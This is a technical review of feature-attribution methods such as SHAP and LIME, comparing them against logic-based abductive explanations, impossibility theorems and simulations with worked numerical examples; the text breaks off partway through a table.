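nuSHAP and FFA define importance differently and can disagree with each other, so even a perfectly measured disagreement between SHAP and either one would not establish that SHAP's ranking is wrong. They disagree, for example, on the function f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND (x₃ OR x₄)) at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with all inputs equally likely. The abductive explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, which give the following exact values.

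| Feature | FFA | Corrected SHAP score (nuSHAP's target) | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0.026 |

FFA ranks feature 2 first because it occurs in two of the three explanations, but the corrected SHAP score ranks feature 1 first because feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction. The ordinary SHAP score gives the same full ranking as the corrected one, so both would be wrong if an experiment used FFA as its reference.

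All four features are relevant here, so relevance alone cannot determine their order. Marques-Silva and colleagues themselves write that alternatives such as FFA can give unsatisfactory results. Yu and colleagues consider the objection that a feature in many short explanations should count for more than one in equally many long ones, and they offer a weighted version of FFA that divides each explanation's credit among its features. In this example, the weighted version gives features 1 and 2 the same score, 1/3, which produces another ranking. Low overlap with any of these rankings counts against SHAP only if there is a separate reason to prefer that ranking.

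## Theorems and simulations that use other standards of importance

The comparisons so far measure SHAP and LIME against abductive explanations, a standard their defenders need not accept. Other researchers have criticised both methods without using formal logic. They ask whether a person can act on a score, whether the model uses the input, how the output responds to small changes, and whether a ranking recovers coefficients known in advance.

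### Scores that people can act on

Kumar and colleagues start from what people want explanations for, such as finding out how to get a better result. Suppose a model with one feature outputs f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output is 0, so the feature scores 2. This score correctly measures how far the output is above average, but it doesn't show what to change. A positive score could lead this person to raise x further, but any change would lower the output because 2 is the maximum.

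Kumar and colleagues also argue that the linearity axiom suits models that are sums but has little justification for other models. In a product of independent features that each average 0, every set of features except the full one is worth 0, so the features all score equally. For f = x₁x₂ at (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature scores 1/2. Yet raising x₁ by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 adds 10. Relevance doesn't separate the two features either, because the output is fixed only when both features are.

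Another purpose is to understand why one thing happened and not another. SHAP compares the output with the average output, which may not be the output for any possible input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle has both, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues think this preference conflicts with splitting the credit between all three causes, as SHAP does. The example is an objection to sharing credit, but SHAP still sensibly ranks the necessary cause far ahead. If every combination is equally likely, temperature scores 11/24 and each mutation scores 1/12.

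Their evidence about users is more worrying. They cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. These problems could remain even if every score matched the logic-based standard of importance.

### An input the model never reads

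When features are correlated, the scores depend on the method used to fill in the unknown features. The conditional version follows the definition of the SHAP score and uses the known features to infer the unknown ones. The marginal version fills in the unknown features without considering the known ones, as Kernel SHAP does.

A hypothetical model outputs x₁ and does not use x₂. In its data, (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 40% of the inputs, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 10%. The instance being explained is (1, 1).

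| Features known to be 1 | Conditional worth | Marginal worth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, feature 1 scores 0.35 and feature 2 scores 0.15, because x₂ = 1 makes x₁ = 1 more likely. In the marginal version, the scores are 0.5 and 0.

An input the model ignores can get as much credit as the one it uses. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a model that outputs y² and ignores x. The data consist of (1, 1), (1, 2) and, very rarely, (5, 5). For the instance (5, 5), either value identifies the whole input, so whichever feature is revealed first gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores about 11.25. The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because x is not a null player in the conditional game.

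They also found that the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the seven of ten features that a linear model of diabetes progression did not use. The scores were also fragile, because few patients share exact values on continuous measurements. If every value in the data is unique, knowing the value of any one feature identifies the patient, and all the features get equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise gave body mass index and sex identical scores.

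Whether the unread input's score is a mistake depends on the question. Someone checking whether a lender's model uses a protected attribute could wrongly conclude from the conditional version that it does. Someone worried about proxies, such as a neighbourhood standing in for race, may want the score to show that link. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice of version depends on the application, with examples from credit risk and biological discovery.

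Both versions have drawbacks. The conditional version needs an estimate of how all the features depend on each other, and its scores change when someone adds a copy of a feature. In the example f = x₁ AND x₂ at (1, 1), with independent features, each feature scored 3/8. If a third feature that always equals x₂ is added, Kumar and colleagues' formulas give x₁ a score of 5/12, and x₂ and its copy 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. Adding the copy therefore moves credit to x₁, even though the model's output is the same for every real input.

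The marginal version avoids crediting features the model doesn't use, but it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. For example, if a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it at random produces impossible inputs, and the model's outputs on those inputs affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that Kernel SHAP made the models look fair.

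The choice makes no difference to the formal critics' counterexamples, whose features are independent.

### Why a score can't reveal local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) judges a method by whether its scores show how the model responds to a change in one feature. Its theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Both properties refer to a baseline, the distribution of inputs that the instance is compared with.

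- A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output taken over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This differs from the Shapley axiom of the same name, which concerns the sum of any two games.

Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the instance. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated. In the example above, feature 2's own function is zero, so a linear method would have to give it a score of 0, but conditional SHAP gives it 0.15.

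The theorem concerns a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. The null hypothesis is that the output follows one particular function over this range, and the alternative is that it follows another. For example, one function might increase with the feature and the other decrease. The user may use any rule that sets the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis from the scores alone.

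Two numbers measure the quality of the test. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a rich enough class of models,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 + 1/2.

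The proof uses models that depend on only one feature. For these models, completeness and linearity imply that the feature's score equals the output for the instance minus the average output. The average includes outputs for inputs far from the instance, so one can set the score to any value without changing the model near the instance.

For example, suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the instance is x = 0. The models f = x and f = −x both output 0 at that point and average 0, so x scores 0 in both. Suppose we then keep each function unchanged between −0.2 and 0.2, but bend it downwards outside that range until its average is −1. The score becomes 1 in both models, although raising x slightly from 0 still raises one output and lowers the other. Since the scores are identical, the user has to reject the null hypothesis with the same probability r for both models. Specificity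 is then at most 1 − r and sensitivity at most r.

A class of models is rich enough if it contains such functions, which bend in only a few places. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The feature must also vary continuously or take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the range being tested. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to yes-or-no features, which the formal critique covers in detail.

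### What the theorem leaves open

Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over every model in the class. The theorem shows that scores alone can't guarantee a correct answer, but a test might still work well on the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways.

The first example uses simple models of the form f = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and n is fixed at 2 or more. At x = 1, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of models for a range of baselines.

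Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They took 20 test examples from each dataset and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. This showed whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both answers from each method's feature scores. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, predictions from every method were close to guessing.

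People use SHAP to answer questions about small changes, though a defender can object that a comparison with the average was never meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion "had no effect" on the measured survival outcome.

The theorem does not apply to several methods and tasks. For a linear model with a known baseline, dividing a feature's SHAP score by the difference between its value and its average gives its coefficient, unless that difference is zero. For very small changes, the gradient measures sensitivity perfectly. The theorem does not cover LIME because LIME isn't complete, but that doesn't guarantee that LIME works.

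The most general alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough random queries will detect whether it is sensitive to the feature, with any desired reliability. In one example, ten features change by up to 5% and the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output. About 20,000 queries give perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this method works best for questions about a few features.

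### When LIME misses a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. They studied the default version for tables of continuous features, which cuts each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data. To create a sample, LIME picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from it. It then fits a linear formula that uses only whether each feature's value is in the same bin as the instance's value, and it gives less weight to samples with more values in other bins.

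Some of the results are reassuring. A feature that the model never reads gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, even if it is correlated with one that the model does read. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a feature is

model's coefficient × (average value in the instance's bin − mean of the other bins' averages)

However, the second factor can be zero. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and equals 1 in the instance. With four bins, the averages are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The instance is in the third bin, so the factor is 2.5 − (−0.83), or about 3.3. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instance is in the middle bin, where the factor is 0, so LIME gives the feature zero weight however large its coefficient in the model. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to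 five brought every LIME coefficient close to zero.

Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that the width of the weighting could also hide a feature. It analysed a simplified version of LIME on the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that the model did not use. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on them equally strongly. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared. The later analysis shows that in the default version of LIME, the width does not affect the coefficients for linear models. It still affects them for other models, and in one model of wine quality a coefficient changed sign as the width varied.

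LIME makes a different error on decision trees, which bears directly on the formal critique. It can give a feature a large coefficient where the model's output is constant, if the instance's value for that feature falls in the same range as in a distant region where the output is high. Suppose a model outputs 1 if both features are in their top quarter and 0 otherwise. In the instance, feature 1 is in its top quarter and feature 2 is in its bottom quarter, so the output is 0. Feature 2 alone guarantees this output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. If all samples have equal weight, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives feature 1 a coefficient of 1/4 and feature 2 a coefficient of −1/12. With the default weights, feature 1's coefficient is still about twice as large as feature 2's in absolute value. By contrast, if the features are independent and evenly spread, SHAP gives feature 1 a score of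 3/32 and feature 2 a score of −5/32, so it ranks the deciding feature first.

Later papers extend the theory to text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that LIME's coefficients are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's coefficient for a patch of an image resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores in that patch. This suggests that LIME could share some of the weaknesses of Integrated Gradients on images.

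It is less clear how many samples LIME needs. *GLIME* (2023) proves a sufficient number of samples that contains the factor 2⁴ᵈ for d features, which is about a trillion for ten features. Far fewer may be enough. Garreau and von Luxburg's predictions closely matched the output of tabular LIME with 5,000 samples, for both ten and twenty features.

### A simulation with correlated features

In *Explainability in machine learning*, published in June 2026, Bank of England staff members Cickovic and Serafino simulated how correlation affects rankings. They generated two datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features each. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation was about 0.20 and a few pairs were more strongly related. In both, the target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

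Cickovic and Serafino fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes with one feature, and permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled. They compared each ranking with the order of the true weights for the top ten features, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

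With independent features, the agreement was close to 1 for all four methods. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

The rankings are judged here against the process that generated the data, which can differ from the fitted model. When two features carry similar information, a model may rely on the one with the smaller true weight. An explanation that ranks that feature highly describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the true weights. The low agreement therefore reflects both errors in the explanations and differences between the models and the true formula. Separating the two would require comparing each ranking with the fitted model itself.

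For linear models, marginal SHAP's formula uses only a feature's fitted coefficient and its distance from its average value, so correlation has no effect on the formula. If SHAP's ranking for the linear regression gets worse, the likely causes are errors in the fitted coefficients or differences in how widely the features vary.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that these methods are reliable only when features are independent. But independence isn't enough, because the features in the first college tree are independent and SHAP still gives the deciding feature a score of zero. The tree exposes a weakness in how SHAP handles interactions, which the simulated data can't show because their features are correlated but don't interact. The simulations instead expose a weakness in handling correlation.

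### Agreement and disagreement with the formal critique

Huang and Marques-Silva agree most clearly with Bilodeau and colleagues that a relevant feature can score zero. If changing one feature alone moves the output by more than the tolerance, that feature is a contrastive explanation by itself and is therefore relevant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a feature can score zero in any sufficiently rich class of models. Huang and Marques-Silva use particular functions to show that relevant features can score zero.

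The two standards also partly agree about non-zero scores. Changing an irrelevant feature alone, by any amount, can't change the prediction, so a user who takes a large score for that feature as a sign of sensitivity is wrong by either standard. An input the model never uses is the extreme case because it is irrelevant to every instance, but it scores above zero only in the conditional version of Shapley values, and only when features are correlated.

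The standards conflict over features that matter only in combination with others, or only far from the instance. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is flat around the instance but very different further away. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a large score for that feature misleading, because small changes to it have no effect. The formal critics would not object to the score, because the feature is relevant for a small enough tolerance.

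Bilodeau and colleagues also make a weaker claim than the formal critics do. They show that a user can't infer a feature's local effect from its score, but their result doesn't establish what the score should have been. It takes a separate argument to show that an irrelevant feature should score zero even if the model reads it and its value changes the expected output.

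## Whether a feature outside every minimal explanation is unimportant

The critique has two premises: a feature that occurs in no abductive explanation should score zero, and a feature that occurs in at least one should have a nonzero score. Huang and Marques-Silva defend the first premise by appealing to simplicity, the values an irrelevant feature can take, and the changes that alter a prediction. A defender of SHAP can accept all the facts they cite and still reject the premise, because SHAP scores measure something different.

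### The critics' reasons

Huang and Marques-Silva point out that if a set of features guarantees the prediction and includes an irrelevant feature, it always contains a smaller set that gives the same guarantee without that feature. By Occam's razor, they see no reason to choose the larger set. In the college example, honors status alone guarantees the prediction, and adding the household doesn't strengthen that guarantee.

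This reasoning is sound for sets of features, because adding or removing an irrelevant feature never changes whether a set guarantees the prediction. But SHAP scores measure changes in an expected output, which an irrelevant feature can also cause. The reasoning therefore justifies a score of zero only if importance means helping to guarantee the prediction, and that definition is in dispute.

Huang and Marques-Silva also point out that once the features in an abductive explanation have the instance's values, an irrelevant feature can take any value without changing the prediction. They express this as a formula and conclude that the feature is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". As printed, however, the formula is true of relevant features too. It concerns inputs that match the instance on an abductive explanation and also give feature p some chosen value. If the explanation contains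 p and the chosen value differs from the instance's, no input meets both conditions, so the formula is vacuously true.

Dropping the requirement that p match the instance repairs the formula. It then holds only for irrelevant features, because removing p from a minimal explanation that contains it leaves features that no longer guarantee the decision. Even so, an irrelevant feature can vary without changing the decision only because other features are already fixed, and SHAP also counts cases where those features are not fixed.

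The last argument concerns adversarial examples. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that if an altered input changes the prediction and every alteration is needed to change it, then no irrelevant feature has been altered. They present this as further support, but it already follows from the definition of relevance by duality, because the altered features form a contrastive explanation. The result does give irrelevance a practical meaning, which is that nobody has to alter an irrelevant feature to get a different prediction.

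That meaning depends on counting how many features change and ignoring how much they change. Huang and Marques-Silva limit their result to features that are not real-valued and note that other distances could be considered for real-valued ones. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 60,000, and also anyone with an income of at least 42,000 and savings of at least 5,000. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and savings of 4,000 is refused. Her income alone guarantees the refusal, so her savings are irrelevant. Yet the easiest way for her to get the loan is to earn 2,000 more and save 1,000 more, because without the extra savings she would have to earn 20,000 more. An irrelevant feature can therefore still be part of the easiest way to change the outcome.

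Another possible objection is that the result depends on what "minimal" means. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that a feature that is irrelevant under their definition remains irrelevant if only the explanations with the fewest features count. The converse is false. For f = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃) at (1, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, so all three features are relevant, but only feature 1 would be if only the shortest explanation counted. Their definition is therefore the stricter test for irrelevance, which strengthens their argument.

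### What a score of −1/8 measures

The function f = x₁ OR x₂ at the input (1, 0) is a simple case of the disagreement. The output is 1, and x₁ = 1 guarantees it. Changing x₁ to 0 changes the output, but changing x₂ to 1 does not, so only feature 1 is relevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the worths are as follows.

| What is known | Worth (expected output) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
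| x₂ = 0 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 |

Feature 1 adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so it scores the average, 3/8. Feature 2 subtracts 1/4 if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so it scores −1/8. Feature 1, the relevant one, ranks first with three times the absolute score of feature 2, so the only question is whether feature 2 should have scored zero.

A defender of Shapley values can point out that the scores divide the gap of 1/4 between the output, 1, and the average output, 3/4. Someone who knows neither feature gives an output of 1 a probability of 3/4, and must lower it to 1/2 on learning that x₂ = 0. So x₂ = 0 is evidence against an output of 1, and its score of −1/8 is the average effect of that evidence over the two orders in which the features can be learned. Evidence can point away from the truth, as when a patient who has a disease tests negative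 for it.

A five-member committee that decides by majority passes a proposal by three votes to two. The three votes in favour guarantee the result, so the two votes against are irrelevant by the logical standard. If every combination of votes was equally likely beforehand, each vote in favour has a SHAP score of about 0.27 and each vote against a score of about −0.15. Some people would agree with the logical standard that the losing votes had no importance for the result, while others would say that they counted against it and lost, which fits their negative SHAP scores.

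The critics reply that users are not told they are reading a summary of evidence. Lundberg and Lee, in their abstract, offer an importance value for a particular prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as attributing "relevance to features according to how the model relies on them". Létoffé and colleagues therefore take a score of zero to mean that a feature has no importance for the prediction, and Huang and Marques-Silva take a non-zero score to mean that the feature can contribute to changing the prediction. That reading is wrong for the score of −1/8 in the OR example, because the only input with an output of 0 is (0, 0), where x₂ has the same value as in the instance.

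A defender can answer that this reading goes beyond the formula. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) describes a score more neutrally, as a feature's average contribution over all the sets that contain it. But that description is less useful to someone who wants to know what determined the output. Feature 2 scores 1/8 at (1, 1), where it is relevant, and −1/8 at (1, 0), where it is irrelevant. A chart of absolute scores would show bars of the same length for the two inputs.

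Reading the scores as evidence also helps less with the second premise. In the first college tree, honors status changes the expected prediction whenever it is added, but the increases and decreases cancel to give a score of zero. A defender can say that zero means no net evidence, but a user who didn't know about the cancelling would read it as no effect. Huang and Marques-Silva write that it would "mystify" them if the scores had any meaning that did not mislead people in such cases. The average change in the expected prediction is such a meaning, but only for users who know that the score measures this. Huang and Marques-Silva also acknowledge that Štrumbelj and Kononenko never formally defined "influence" or "effect", so their own refutation assumes the ordinary meanings of those words.

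### Two kinds of ground truth

Perhaps neither side has the only correct standard. In *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) argue that even a trivial model can have two different true explanations. They compare Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets. A set of features is a minimal sufficient subset if the model gives almost the same output when all other features are removed, but not when any feature in the set is removed too.

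Their first example is a model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

| Review | Output | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.4, good 0.3 | nice |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116 | very, good |

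In the second review, "nice" has about three times the Shapley value of "very", although the model returned 0.9 because of the phrase "very good". This is because Shapley values depend on what the model would return if some of the words were missing. Without "good", the model still returns 0.7 because of "nice", while "very" contributes nothing by itself. Camburu and colleagues describe Shapley values as average importance over a neighbourhood of the instance, and minimal sufficient subsets as importance for the instance in isolation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls these two types neighbourhood and pointwise explanations.

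The Shapley values for the first review don't show whether the model needs both "nice" and "good" or only one of them. The minimal sufficient subset does, but it can leave out features that cancel each other out. Another model adds up a beer's scores for appearance, smell and taste, and limits the total to between −1 and 1. A beer with an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6) gets a total of 1. The minimal sufficient subset is "amazing" and "appearance", which leaves out the smell and taste that the model also used. The Shapley values include them, but give the word "smell" 0.15 and "taste" 0.03, although the model treats the two aspects equally.

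A third model rates only smell, and applies each opinion word to the nearest aspect of the beer. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the output is −0.3, and "peculiar" and "smell" form the minimal sufficient subset. The Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar", because the model applies "horrible" to the smell when "Tastes" is removed. If "amazing" replaces "horrible", the output stays at −0.3 but the value of "Tastes" drops to 0.02. This supports the critics, whose college trees show the same sensitivity to cases that do not affect the prediction.

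Abductive explanations are stricter than minimal sufficient subsets, because they must hold whatever replaces the other features, not only when those features are missing. The beer example is therefore weaker evidence against the critics than it appears. Replacing "bad" with "horrible" would lower the total from 1 to 0.6, so "bad" is relevant by the logical standard, and so is "good". But the stricter standard has a drawback in the first film review, where "nice" alone no longer guarantees 0.7 because other words could be replaced with "very good".

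People's intuitions don't settle the question either. Camburu and colleagues discuss a user study by Lundberg and Lee in which three people with scores of 5, 4 and 0 jointly earn money according to the highest score. All the participants divided the 5 into 3, 2 and 0, exactly as the Shapley value does. But Camburu and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee don't report how many participants there were or what instructions they received. Sharing out money is also a question of fairness, which the Shapley value was designed for, and people's answers to it may not carry over to what determined a prediction.

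For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the Shapley value gives each input half the credit, while Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x₁, the smaller input. The developers of Integrated Gradients considered the choice between these answers subjective. Camburu and colleagues let users choose between Shapley values and minimal explanations, provided they are told the difference, and suggest that using both may work better than using either alone. For the first film review, the two together show that "nice" was enough, and that "good" was redundant there but still affects the model's predictions elsewhere.

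### Who has answered the critique

Camburu and colleagues published their paper before the critique appeared, so it isn't a reply. Independent published replies seem to be very rare, and no paper by SHAP's developers or another group appears to work through the counterexamples and defend the scores. Most papers making the critique come from one group, around Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé. The best record of objections to the critique is in the critics' own rebuttals, some of which, according to Huang and Marques-Silva, respond to comments on their earlier reports. A defence of SHAP therefore has to draw on what the scores are designed to do and on work with other aims.

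Some outside support comes from database theory. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how to measure each fact's responsibility for the answer to a database query, cites the critique as a reason to doubt SHAP's guarantees. Under one of its axioms, which is close to the critics' premises, a fact gets zero if it belongs to no minimal set of facts that makes the answer true, and a positive score if it belongs to at least one.

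That axiom is easier to accept for databases than for classifiers. The database queries are monotone, which means that adding facts never makes a true answer false. Removing a fact that belongs to no minimal set therefore never changes the answer, whichever other facts remain. But a feature that is irrelevant to a classifier's decision on one input can matter on another. In the OR example, x₂ decides the output whenever x₁ is 0.

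In a July 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) still described the core premises of LIME, SHAP and similar methods as disproved, and noted that the papers behind them have more than 120,000 citations. People who teach SHAP may not engage with the dispute. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh (2026) introduced SHAP to a book club of the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners without discussing the critique, but warned that SHAP offers only a rationalisation consistent with the model's behaviour, not necessarily the underlying reason. He advised choosing a method by what the explanation is for.

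The lack of replies is weak evidence for either side, because researchers may accept the counterexamples, consider them irrelevant, or not know about them. In any case, few papers examine how Shapley values relate to sufficiency and necessity, according to *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024).

### Guarantees that cover impossible inputs

One weakness of the logical standard is that an abductive explanation must hold even for combinations of feature values that never occur, so a single impossible input can invalidate it. The SHAP tool also uses impossible inputs, such as the six-foot one-year-olds in an example by Sheh, but there an impossible input only shifts an average.

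One answer is to check the guarantee only for inputs that satisfy known constraints, as *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* does. But this can make a feature relevant even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model approves all adults and rejects all children, and the data also record who holds a licence that only adults can get. For an adult with a licence, being an adult guarantees approval. Holding the licence also guarantees it under the constraint, because no child has one. The abductive explanations are now {adult} and {licence}, so both features are relevant.

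The same choice arises in SHAP, because its conditional version gives the licence some credit and its marginal version gives it none. A critic who adopts the constraint can no longer object when conditional SHAP gives the licence credit. Without the constraint, the licence is irrelevant, but the guarantee must then also hold for children with licences, who don't exist.

### One exception in half a million

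Relevance is also all-or-nothing. Suppose a model has 20 yes-or-no features and outputs x₁, except that it outputs 0 when x₁ is 1 and all the other features are 0. In the instance being explained, every feature is 1, so the output is 1. Fixing x₁ = 1 preserves this output for all but one of the 524,288 ways to fill in the other features. An abductive explanation must guarantee the output, so it has to include one more feature to rule out the exception. Any of the other 19 will do, so all 20 features are relevant.

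If all inputs are equally likely, feature 1 has a SHAP score of almost exactly 0.5, and each of the other 19 features has a score of about 0.00000005. Most people would find these scores a better description of the model than a list of 20 relevant features. The scores also weaken the second premise, because rounding the 19 small ones to zero would do no harm in most applications, even though those features are relevant.

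The critics' best answer is that some applications can't tolerate even one exception. Huang and Marques-Silva are concerned with high-risk and safety-critical uses, where they consider any possibility of misleading decision-makers unacceptable. If the one exception is the case in which a machine fails, a user needs to know which features rule it out.

For less demanding uses, the guarantee can be relaxed. Marques-Silva notes that a set of features can be sufficient for a prediction either with certainty or with some probability. A probabilistic explanation is a minimal set of features that preserves the prediction with at least a chosen probability. With a threshold of 99%, the only such explanation in the 20-feature example is {1}, so the other 19 features become irrelevant.

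This solution loses some of the advantages of logic. The user has to choose a threshold and say how likely each input is, so the result depends on the distribution, as a SHAP score does. Fixing another feature can also make a set that met the threshold fail it. In the OR example at (1, 0), the output is 1 with probability 3/4 when nothing is fixed, which meets a threshold of 70%. Fixing x₂ = 0 lowers the probability to 1/2, which does not. The usual method of freeing one feature at a time can therefore stop too early. If it tries to free feature 1 first, it has to keep that feature fixed and ends with {1}, although the empty set was enough.

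The drop from 3/4 to 1/2 also gives feature 2 its SHAP score of −1/8. x₂ = 0 makes no difference to whether a set is sufficient under an absolute guarantee, but it can under a partial one. So the more the logical standard allows for probability, the harder it is to say that feature 2 has no bearing on the prediction.

### When explanations are long

Marques-Silva equates interpretability with explanations that are short and contain nothing superfluous. Abductive explanations never contain anything superfluous, but they can be long. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of 101 yes-or-no features, all of which are 1. Any 51 of them guarantee the output, and no smaller set does, so there are about 2 × 10²⁹ abductive explanations. Every feature is relevant, as is every feature in the 20-feature example, although the two models work very differently.

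SHAP gives each of the 101 features a score of 1/202, which shows that they all count equally but not that 51 of them are enough to guarantee the output. An abductive explanation has to list 51 features because a shorter list would not guarantee the output. A user who needs a single reason can take one such explanation, but it would not show that the other 50 features matter just as much. Graded scores built on abductive explanations are one way to include those features.

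Finding even one explanation can also be difficult. According to Marques-Silva, as of 2022 this was hard in theory but manageable in practice for random forests and boosted trees, and hard in both theory and practice for neural networks.

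## Replacing the game behind the Shapley value

The critics blame SHAP's failures on its characteristic function, which assigns a worth to each set of features, and not on Shapley's formula, which divides that worth among the features. If they are right, the failures should remain when the formula changes and disappear when the characteristic function changes. The first college tree, where honors status alone determines the prediction but scores zero, is a good test case.

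One way to change the formula is to use the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power. It also averages what a player adds to each set, but it gives every set the same weight, whatever its size. Honors status adds −5/12, −2/3, 1/2 and 1/2 to the four sets without it, so its Banzhaf score is −1/48. The household scores 3/48 and the field of study −25/48, so the deciding feature still ranks last.

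We can keep Shapley's formula but change the characteristic function, so that a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Only sets that include honors status guarantee the prediction, so honors status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. In this tree, then, the failure comes from the original characteristic function.

Some new characteristic functions don't solve the problem, however. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* tests the baseline version, which fills in unknown features with fixed reference values. In its example, the model outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise, the instance is (1, 1), and the reference values are (0, 0). The worth is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 2 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, which averages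 to 0. The deciding feature therefore scores 0 again, while the irrelevant feature 2 scores 1.

### What the critics require

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* lists the properties that a characteristic function should have:

- **Value independence:** Renaming the classes must not change the scores, as long as no other class gets the same name as the instance's class. The two college trees differ only by such a renaming, yet their SHAP scores differ.
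- **Compliance with relevance:** A feature must score zero if it is irrelevant, and only then.
- **Numerical neutrality:** The scores must also make sense when the classes are names, such as types of loan, that have no numerical value.

These properties were chosen to rule out the failures already found, so a score that has all three avoids those failures by design. The paper acknowledges that other problems might require more properties. The second property also assumes the logical standard of relevance, which a defender of SHAP can reject. None of the three determines how to rank the relevant features among themselves.

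### Asking only whether the output is the same

The paper's first proposal, the similarity game, replaces the model's output with a yes or no for whether that output counts as the same as the instance's. A set of features is worth the probability of a yes when those features have the instance's values and the others vary. In the sufficiency game, used for the college tree above, a set is worth 1 if that probability is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise.

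For the two-feature table, where the instance is (1, 1) with output 1, the worths are as follows.

| Features known to be 1 | Outputs that remain possible | Similarity game | Sufficiency game |
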